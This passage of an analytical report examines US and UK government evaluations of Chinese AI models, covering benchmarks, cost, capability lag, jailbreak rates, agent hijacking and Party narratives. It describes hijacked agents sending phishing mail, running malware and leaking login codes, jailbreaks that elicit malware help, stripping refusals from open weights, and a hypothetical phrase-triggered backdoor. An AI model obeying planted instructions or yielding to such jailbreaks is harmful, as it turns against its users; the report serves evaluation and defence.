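The "20%" is a relative figure and the low end of a range. On SWE-bench, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8%, a lead of 22% in relative terms and 12 percentage points in absolute terms. On the two hacking benchmarks, the best American model solved over 80% more tasks than V3.1, a large lead in both relative and absolute terms. On MMLU-Pro, the lead is about one percentage point.

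The "best US model" also varies by benchmark. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three of the eight benchmarks. It beat gpt-oss, the only open-weight American model in the comparison, on six, losing only on the two hacking tests. V3.1 had also more than doubled R1's scores on Cybench and SWE-bench within the year.

GPT-5's lead on Cybench came partly from solutions it found online. CAISI staff read transcripts of the test runs and found three such cases for GPT-5 and none for R1 or R1-0528. Even if each case counted as a whole task out of 40, removing all three would lower GPT-5's score by 7.5 points and leave it 26 points ahead of V3.1.

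The test setup also affects software scores. The center found that developers' published results were often higher than outsiders' measurements, especially on the software benchmark, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. It attributed this to chance and to differences in agent software, tools and the limit on tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). These are reasons to distrust small gaps in the table, but not a gap of 30 points.

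### Cost

DeepSeek's selling point was its price, so the center compared what different models cost to do the same work. It found that one American model, which Axios identified as GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 across the 13 performance benchmarks, at a similar level of performance. Ticong reported that the center had compared total costs, including retries and calls to outside tools. This is fairer than comparing list prices, because a model with a low price per token can be expensive if it needs many more tokens to finish.

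The center paired V3.1 with GPT-5-mini, a smaller American model, so that the two would be in the same performance class, and it acknowledged the limits of the comparison. The choice was sound, since comparing V3.1 with the full GPT-5 would have confused price with ability, but one pairing does not show that American models in general are cheaper. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* misstated the figure as DeepSeek costing "35% more". If GPT-5-mini costs 65 cents for work that costs a dollar on V3.1, DeepSeek is 54% more expensive.

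The price comparison also went out of date quickly. An article carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC noted that the comparison used the companies' online prices and that, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis, DeepSeek's newer models had cut them by more than half with no loss of performance. At half its earlier price, DeepSeek would be 23% cheaper than GPT-5-mini. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* pointed out that the new version, V3.2-Exp, came out in the same week as the center's report. By May 2026 the center found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than the American reference model on five of seven benchmarks.

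The cost comparison does not cover people who run the weights on their own machines, who pay for hardware and electricity instead of tokens. The center also reported that DeepSeek responded more slowly (1.7 seconds on average, against 1.2 for the leading American models) and could take in less text at once, but both depend partly on who hosts the model.

### Agent hijacking

An AI agent that reads email or web pages can come across instructions planted by an attacker. In agent hijacking, the agent follows them and abandons its user's task. The center had studied this before with AgentDojo, a test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, team chat and banking. In a typical scenario, the agent has an ordinary task, some of the data it needs contains the attacker's instructions, and the attack counts as successful if the agent carries them out.

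In the September evaluation, agents built on R1-0528, which NIST called DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details in a simulated environment.

NIST's press release has the ratio but not the two rates behind it, and a ratio means little without them. Twelve times a small number can be small or large:

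| US hijacking rate | Rate 12 times as high | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6% | 5.5 |
| 2% | 24% | 22 |
| 4% | 48% | 44 |
| 8% | 96% | 88 |

All four rows would justify the same headline, though either agent would usually withstand a single attack in the top row, while the DeepSeek agent would almost always fail in the bottom row. A ratio of 12 is possible only if the American rate is no higher than about 8.3%, because the DeepSeek rate cannot exceed 100%.

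Low rates also make the ratio unstable. Suppose each agent faces 200 attacks, and the American one falls for 2 and the DeepSeek one for 24, a ratio of 12. If the American agent had fallen for 4, which could easily happen by chance, the ratio would drop to 6 with no change in DeepSeek's behavior.

Individual results that reporters took from the full report suggest that the real gap was wide. Ticong reported that R1 tried to pass on two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the American models, a ratio of about 9. According to Daily Security Review, V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48% of attempts and the leading American model in none, so no ratio can be calculated. DeepSeek's agents were easy to hijack in absolute terms, which a headline of "37% against 4%" would have shown better than "12 times".

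The practical difference also depends on how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt on the American agent has a 4% chance of success and attempts are independent, at least one of ten succeeds about a third of the time (1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 34%). At the DeepSeek agent's 48%, at least one of ten nearly always succeeds, so that agent is only about three times as likely to be compromised. After 50 attempts, the chance of compromising the American agent reaches 87%. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures overstate how quickly repeated attempts raise the chance of success, but repetition does narrow the gap between the agents.

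There is another reason not to rely on the low American figure. CAISI's earlier study of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had led it to warn that testers must adapt attacks to each model, because a model can look safe against familiar attacks and fail against new ones. CAISI later discussed a public competition in which attackers hijacked every model at least once. Success rates ran from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold gap between two American models.

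DeepSeek has since released its own agent product. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) found several distinct ways in which that product failed and concluded that overall success rates are not enough by themselves. It argued for testing the whole system that a company deploys, including its tools, file readers and permissions. The center ran a narrower test of how DeepSeek's models behaved inside the center's own agent software.

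### Jailbreaks

To test safeguards, the center sent the models openly malicious requests combined with a common jailbreaking technique. NIST reported that R1-0528 responded to 94% of them and the American reference models to 8%. Ticong gave ranges from the full report of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models, and noted detailed replies on phishing and malware.

Other testers had found similar results in early 2025. A State of Tennessee security assessment of DeepSeek cited a test by the network company Cisco in which R1 blocked none of the harmful prompts, while attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o worked 14% of the time. *China's DeepSeek AI is full of misinformation* (Meyer, 2025) reported in January that researchers had tricked DeepSeek's AI into giving bomb-making instructions.

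An academic comparison, *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (June 2025), had less one-sided results. It tested both families against several known attack methods and found GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo the most robust overall. One method succeeded against DeepSeek models 33% to 40% of the time and against GPT-4 models 13% to 19% of the time. But another succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo 58% of the time and against DeepSeek models 37% to 53% of the time. The study used older OpenAI models than the center did, so the two evaluations don't contradict each other, but its results suggest that a comparison using one technique could come out quite differently with another.

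The low American figure warrants the same caution. Both institutes had easily got past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards in 2024, so the 8% response rate to a common jailbreaking technique in 2025 may mean that American companies had improved, or that they had trained their models against that technique. The rate doesn't show how well the models would resist a skilled attacker with plenty of time.

The jailbreak rate matters to a company that uses DeepSeek for customer service and doesn't want strangers to extract malware from it, though that company can add its own filters. A criminal who downloads the weights doesn't need a jailbreak, because he can retrain the model until it stops refusing. In its later assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI (2026) noted that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. This also applies to gpt-oss,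 which is open-weight too. NIST's summary gives one pooled figure for the American models, so it does not show whether gpt-oss resisted jailbreaks as well as the two closed models.

Analysts disagree about why DeepSeek's safeguards were weak. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that DeepSeek had sacrificed protections because the Chinese Communist Party wanted speed and influence. Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, blamed a smaller budget for safety training. The center's tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

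### Chinese Communist Party narratives

The center also tested how often models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's line, using 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese. NIST reported that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" narratives as the American ones.

CAISI explained the scoring more fully in December. Each question has a set of Party talking points attached to it, and a model's score is the average percentage of those points that its answers agree with. On the September questions, Ticong reported, V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2% to 3% for the American models. V3.1's rate was therefore about twice theirs in English and four to six times theirs in Chinese. Most American users write in English, and for them "four times" overstates the difference with V3.1. The English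 rates are also low for both V3.1 and the American models.

A score like this depends heavily on the questions and on who decides which narratives are inaccurate. Here, a government body instructed to look for a rival's propaganda decided. In December the center expanded both the questions and the list of talking points, and R1-0528 scored about 26% in Chinese. The center warned that the old and new scores are not comparable. The measure also seems better at detecting propaganda than refusals to answer. A model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre may agree with no talking point and score zero, though it has arguably censored more than a model that discusses the massacre badly.

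Independent work supports the center's main point. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) used data from the nonprofit SpeechMap.ai and described R1-0528 as the most strictly controlled DeepSeek model up to then, with stock official answers on sensitive topics. In December the center also called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news, audited five Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek's, on false claims promoted by Beijing and warned that such censorship was becoming normal in widely used systems.

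The results vary by language, as they did in the center's evaluation. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic security, reviewed several studies of DeepSeek. Policy Genome asked models from different countries seven questions about the war in Ukraine. It found that DeepSeek's English and Ukrainian answers were largely accurate, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points. An Estonian report found that DeepSeek inserted official Chinese positions into answers about the war without being asked.

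Because the center ran the weights itself, the slant it measured must have come from training, not from a filter on a Chinese server. Running the model on an American computer therefore does not remove the slant. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* also reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official narratives.

A government could reasonably want to know all this, but it is quite different from testing for frontier risks. The American models serve only as the baseline for measuring agreement with Beijing.

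### Downloads

The last part covered how widely people use these models. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing websites had risen nearly 1,000%, or about elevenfold, since January 2025. The count starts in the month DeepSeek released R1, when few people outside the field had heard of the company, so almost any later success would look large as a percentage. Downloads also don't measure the number of users, since one engineer may download a model many times, and a company may download it once and serve thousands of people.

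The center had better evidence in the full report. V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. That was about 25% more than the American open-weight model, gpt-oss, received in its first month. But gpt-oss did better on downloads. CAISI wrote in December that, a month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many downloads as R1 had at the same age and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss, which implies that gpt-oss had more than twice R1's downloads in its first month. NIST could thus claim, with some evidence for each, that DeepSeek lagged in adoption and that its rapid spread was a concern.

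### Severe risks outside the tests

The report covered hacking ability thoroughly, but as a contest between models rather than a question of public safety. NIST's summary treated DeepSeek's low score on CVE-Bench as a shortcoming, but it is good news for the public, because a free model that cannot exploit security flaws is less useful to criminals. The rise in Cybench scores from about 17% for R1 to 40% for V3.1 is more worrying, because nobody can recall these models once people have downloaded them.

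The center reported no tests of biology, chemistry or loss of control. It had methods for biology from its 2024 tests, and Lutnick had put both biosecurity and chemical weapons on its list in June. The omission matters more for DeepSeek than for a closed model, since the jailbreak results suggest that R1-0528 would answer nearly anything. The center did not report whether the model had enough knowledge for its answers to help someone make a weapon. Its staff called the findings preliminary and wanted later work to cover more subjects. They had added tests of biology safeguards by the GLM-5.2 report in July 2026.

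The evaluation also did not answer the senators' question about data passing to Beijing, because a test of downloaded weights cannot detect what a company does with the messages people type into its app. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* concerns DeepSeek's own service and alleges that the company sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure linked to a Chinese military company. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how open weights let people run a model entirely outside the developer's app. The center's findings, unlike the committee's, apply to people who run the model this way.

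### "American AI dominates"

Lutnick described the results more confidently than the center did. "The report is clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", he said, and he called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The center had written that including models in the report did not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general", and that some of its measurements had known methodological limitations. MeriTalk reported both statements.

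The scores support part of what Lutnick said. The best American models led on every benchmark in the table above, and by a wide margin on hacking. "Dominates" does not fit well with a one-point lead on general knowledge, or with gpt-oss scoring below V3.1 on six of the eight benchmarks. His claim about danger is well supported for agents, because a company that connected R1-0528 to its email in 2025 was taking a serious risk. The report contains no evidence of danger to a researcher using the same model offline to check mathematics.

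Politicians used the report immediately. Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped it would bring bipartisan support for a bill banning DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies compared Chinese models to the telecom company Huawei "on steroids". In June 2026, the policy report *Red Lines* (2026) still repeated the hijacking ratio of "12 times" without giving the rates behind it. By then, DeepSeek had replaced the models tested.

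*The Demonization of DeepSeek*, by Hartford, was the angriest criticism and called the evaluation a political hit piece. Hartford disclosed that he has a stake in the matter because he makes models with the refusals removed. His best argument is that NIST did not clearly distinguish between using DeepSeek's app, renting the model from a third party, and running it at home. A user's messages go to DeepSeek only in the first case. NIST warned of risks to national security and cited the growth in downloads as part of the concern, but a downloaded model does not send data to China.

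Some of his other objections are weaker. He complained that the center had compared DeepSeek with no other open models, but it had included gpt-oss. It did leave out Meta's Llama and the French company Mistral's models, which would have helped show whether weak safeguards were specific to Chinese models or common among open models. He objected that the cost comparison had no methodology, but the center had compared the cost of finishing set tasks. He also objected to private benchmarks, which outsiders cannot check. That is a drawback, but private questions keep developers from training on the answers, and the widest gaps in the table are on public benchmarks.

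Hartford invited readers to run DeepSeek's model at home with a network monitor and see that it sends no data. An August 2026 article in Just Security calling for restrictions on Chinese AI accepted this, but argued that running a model locally is not enough because the model still carries the Party's talking points. A network monitor also wouldn't detect a backdoor that made a model write insecure code in response to a particular phrase. Lutnick had told the center in June 2025 to look for backdoors. Hartford is right that the center reported none in DeepSeek's models, but none of its six headline findings came from a search for them.

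## Later evaluations of Chinese models and the gap measured in months

In the ten months after its DeepSeek report, the US center published four more evaluations of Chinese models, the last jointly with the UK institute. Two covered models from Moonshot AI, one covered a new DeepSeek model, and one covered a model from Z.ai. The center changed what it measured each time. In May 2026 it also began to express the American lead as a capability lag, meaning how many months earlier a leading US model reached a given model's current ability.

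| | Kimi K2 Thinking (Dec 2025) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026, with the UK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software, science, mathematics | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Abstract reasoning | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cost | No | Yes | No | No |
| Agent hijacking | No | No | Yes | No |
| Refusal of harmful cyber requests | No | No | Yes | Noted during the hacking tests |
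| Refusal of sensitive biology requests | No | No | Yes | No |
| Party narratives | Yes | No | No | No |
| Downloads | Yes | No | No | No |

### Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its results on 12 December. It judged K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. Most of the scores support this. K2 Thinking tied with V3.1 on the Cybench hacking contests and led it by 1.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, the software engineering test.

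"Modest" understates the result that matters most for public safety. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known security flaws, K2 Thinking solved 50.5% of the tasks, compared with 36.7% for V3.1 and 42.2% for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. K2 Thinking was therefore a better tool for this kind of attack than either model, and anyone could download it. It also scored 93.1% on one of the two mathematics tests, ahead of GPT-5 at 91.8%.

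The center repeated its test for Chinese Communist Party narratives and added Spanish and Arabic. K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The center did not repeat its hijacking and jailbreak tests, so the evaluation did not show whether Moonshot's model shared the weaknesses those tests had found in DeepSeek's ten weeks earlier.

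### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in late April 2026, the same week that OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The center published its evaluation on 1 May and put the new model about eight months behind the American frontier.

Several of the nine benchmarks were new to the series. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking challenges from a training platform run by Arizona State University. PortBench, which the center built and keeps private, asks a model to rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning with puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved and the overall score the center calculated from them.

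| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| PortBench (software) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
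| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

V4 Pro is close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics but far behind it in hacking, in abstract reasoning and on PortBench. It beat Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, on four of the nine tests, but its overall score is 199 points lower.

### How the lag is calculated

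To compare models over several years, the center uses item response theory, a statistical method from exam design that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Here the test-takers are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. A plain average of benchmark scores would not work because testers run different benchmarks on different models, and some benchmarks are much harder than others.

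CAISI chose the simplest version of the theory. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When two models try the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities.

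The center then found the values of θ and δ that best fit the whole grid of results, which in May covered 16 benchmarks and 35 models. It gave equal weight to each of the five domains (cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. It converted the abilities into points on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task.

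GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time. If V4 Pro solves a harder task only 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 61% of the time. The center gave each score a margin of error of 28 points. Shifting the two scores by that much in opposite directions changes the 93% only to 91% or 95%.

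These odds apply to single tasks and overstate the gap in benchmark scores. On the hacking challenges, for example, GPT-5.5's overall odds of success are only about five times V4 Pro's. This is partly because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 Pro solves half of the tasks 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, for an average of 50%. A model with 14 times the odds on every task would average only 56%, because it can gain almost nothing on the easy tasks and still fails most of the hard ones.

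The center converts score gaps into months by comparing models' scores and release dates. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released about eight months earlier, in August 2025. The center also fitted trend lines through the best American and Chinese models over time and found that the American line tends to run about eight months ahead.

The ability gained in a month varies, however. If GPT-5 stands at about 800 points, the American frontier gained some 200 points in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, and another 260 in the eleven weeks from Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5. The same lag in months therefore means a much larger gap in ability when the frontier is moving fast. The lag also doesn't show when a Chinese developer will match GPT-5.5, since that depends on whether Chinese developers can repeat the spring's jump as quickly as they repeated the slower gains before it.

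### The dispute over "eight months"

The center contrasted its result with DeepSeek's. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had selected for its technical report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The center inferred that two-month gap from DeepSeek's data, but DeepSeek's own estimate was more modest. The software developer Simon Willison quoted a passage in which DeepSeek put V4 Pro "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the best models. That is closer to the center's estimate of eight months than the center's comparison suggested.

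Some American analysts thought DeepSeek still understated the gap. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, wrote in *DeepSeek V4* that the gap "feels further" than DeepSeek admitted. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, found DeepSeek's figure broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead, but added that the gap might be widening.

Most of the methodological dispute is about private benchmarks. The center argued that V4 Pro did worse on tests missing from DeepSeek's report, including PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which developers were unlikely to have trained on. Outsiders cannot check PortBench, but Epoch AI, an outside research group that tracks AI progress, notes supporting evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public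 benchmarks.

CAISI also said it had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance. This rules out running many more tests and reporting only the nine worst for DeepSeek, but the set may still have been unbalanced from the start.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, traced the large gap to the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The weighting strengthens their point. ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning, and the hacking challenges were the only cyber test that the center listed for V4 Pro. If the weights apply to the nine listed benchmarks, those two each count for a fifth of the total and PortBench for a tenth, so half of the weight falls on the three tests where V4 Pro trailed most. But these tests also have the most room to tell models apart. All four models in the table score 90% or more in mathematics, so those scores do little to show which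 is better.

Brand and Lambert also objected that the center ran only some of the hacking challenges on V4 Pro and estimated the full score from those. Item response theory is designed partly for cases where test-takers answer different questions, so the shortcut should make the result less precise without biasing it. They also objected that the center scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. That would matter if the center had compared its scores with the leaderboard's, but it scored all the models in its table the same way.

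Brand and Lambert had a better case about the test software. The center gave every model the same simple agent program and a fixed budget of tokens, while developers train their models to work in richer programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Brand and Lambert pointed out that such benchmarks seem to show that AI cannot yet move an application to another programming language, although developers had recently used AI to do this with Bun, a widely used JavaScript tool, in a million-line change. They wanted testers to get the best performance out of every model, including American ones, so it is hard to predict whether this would narrow or widen the gap. AISI found in mid-2026 that raising the token limit changes both how capable a model appears and how fast the frontier seems to advance. Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

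Their preferred comparison was Epoch AI's index, which also combines many benchmarks by item response theory and gives a gap of three to seven months between open and closed models since early 2025. Epoch AI explains that the size of the gap depends on how it is defined. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its staff took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. When they required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher than the older model's, the same data gave six months. Epoch AI also warned that its figure may be too low, because of the private-benchmark problem and because closed labs do not always release their best models.

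In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the German technology site The Decoder suspected the center of having a political agenda. It compared the center's chart, which showed the American lead growing, with an index from Artificial Analysis that showed a fairly steady gap. The two charts use different benchmarks, and neither is clearly the right one. Still, the finding that the gap is widening is much bolder than the finding that it is eight months, and the outside evidence for it is weak.

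### What V4 Pro cost

The center compared costs with a single American model, as it had in September 2025. It excluded American models that did much worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive on tasks that both models solved.

This time the method put DeepSeek at a disadvantage. The center had filtered out the expensive American models, so it compared V4 Pro with the cheapest plausible rival, GPT-5.4 mini, and V4 Pro still usually won on cost. V4 Pro also scored slightly higher overall, at 800 points to 749, though the margins of error overlap. DeepSeek's cost advantage came partly from its low price for text that a model has already processed and can reuse, as when an agent keeps rereading the same files. It charged about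 1.5 cents per million tokens for this text, against 7.5 cents for GPT-5.4 mini, while its price for new input was more than twice OpenAI's.

### GLM-5.2 and the return of the safeguard tests

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), finished on 8 July and published on 17 July, restored the security tests missing from the two previous evaluations. The center concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, about level with GPT-5.2 overall and with Opus 4.6 in hacking. Going by release dates, that puts it six months behind overall and a little over four months behind in hacking.

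Some of the apparent two-month narrowing of the gap in seven weeks probably comes from changes in the benchmarks rather than progress by Chinese developers. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks that the center reported for both. The exception was the hacking challenges, where GLM-5.2 led by 39% to 32%. Although the center may well have fixed each set of benchmarks in advance, between the two reports it dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's worst tests, and added ExploitBench, which V4 Pro did not take.

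ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, deals more directly with severe harm than the hacking contests do. Each test gives a model a version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, with a known flaw, along with the patch that fixes it. The model must then build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of 16 possible steps, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes, that it achieves across 41 such flaws. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 38%, GPT-5.5 41% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57%.

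Press coverage at the time gave a different impression. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), which drew on The Wall Street Journal, reported that researchers rated GLM-5.2 equal to Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios. Both findings can be true, since GLM-5.2 was evidently much better at finding flaws than at turning them into working attacks.

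CAISI tested agent hijacking in a simulated office with email, calendars and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks on practice scenarios to find which worked best against each model, then used those in the real test. None of them succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then had an automated system search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. The second test is more informative, but it covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, so CAISI called GLM-5.2 only "potentially more robust" than other Chinese models.

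To test for cyber misuse, the center wrote 30 openly malicious requests and tried them both plainly and with the best of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when the center ran it as an agent on ten ExploitBench tasks, which have no stated malicious purpose, it never refused. A hacker who describes the job as a technical exercise would therefore get few refusals.

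The biology test is the first in this series. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested. The center measured only whether a model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct, and a detailed wrong answer would not help someone make a weapon. The center still had not reported what a Chinese model knows about dangerous biology.

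The comparison was unequal, but reasonably so. The center tested the American models with the companies' filters on, as the public gets them, and the Chinese models with no added filters, as someone running the weights at home would have them. It did not test Z.ai's own online service, which might block more. The results show only how easily someone can misuse a model by prompting it, not by altering its weights.

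### The UK institute's estimate

The UK institute published a comparison of open-weight and closed models the same month, covering only cyber abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had estimated a gap of four to eight months, but that estimate was based on other organizations' data.

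The institute used 70 short hacking tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each, and simulated company networks in which the model must carry out a whole attack by itself. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, from five months earlier. On a network called "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and was not a frontier model in hacking even then. V4 Pro's lag on this test must therefore be longer than seven months, the top of the headline range. The institute considered the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

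| Measured by | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| US center, from DeepSeek's benchmark data | V4 Pro | 2 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 3 to 6 |
| US center | V4 Pro, five domains | 8 |
| UK institute | V4 Pro, short hacking tasks | 5 |
| UK institute | V4 Pro, simulated network | More than 7 |
| US center, by release dates | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 |
| US center, by release dates | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 |
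| UK institute | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 4 |
| UK institute | GLM-5.2, simulated network | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |

Both governments judged GLM-5.2 equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking, which makes it harder to argue that the American figures are invented. The US center's estimate that V4 Pro lags by eight months is the highest anyone has given, but the UK network test also suggests a lag. Epoch AI has found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

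Other measures cannot be converted into months. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between the US and China at a record low of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May. A gap of a few percent can represent a long time on a benchmark that most models nearly solve, but very little time on a new one.

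The UK institute also found a larger cost difference, because it compared the open models with the large closed models they matched rather than with a small one. On tasks that both models always solved, V4 Pro cost 28 cents per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. AISI used the companies' advertised prices and noted that actual running costs might differ.

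The institute's staff were interested in the lag because companies with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix their own weaknesses before anyone can download a model of similar ability with no safeguards. Four to seven months is not much time to do so. The estimate reflects open models' performance up to June, though, and the institute warned that it does not predict how soon those models would match the large gains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

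### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes tested the model's hacking abilities and published their findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. In 41 tries, K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running any code it chose on the target. The leading models did so in 20 of 41 tries on average.

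On "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average. GLM-5.2 had completed 11, and the best American models 28.5. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. Closed models had first done this that spring, so the lag by this measure was about three months. However, the two most reliable closed models now succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real one would be harder to attack.

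K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes did not say how many months K3 lagged, and their overall cyber score for it rested on ExploitBench alone, with a wide margin of error. The way Moonshot hosted the model had limited them to a few tests. AISI said it would run its fuller set on K3 once the weights were public, but by late October its list of posts showed no such follow-up and no later test of a Chinese model.

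The next important model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, followed quickly, in August, about four months after Mythos Preview appeared. In Z.ai's own tests, it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from GLM-5.2's 24.4%. That would put it close to the 57% Mythos Preview scored in the center's July test, although different testers ran the two. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks so that selected security partners could test the model. It also reports that training the model to find flaws improved its ability to build attacks more than Z.ai had aimed for. A government estimate of how long defenders have would have been most useful at this point.

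### Whether the reports serve a fixed conclusion

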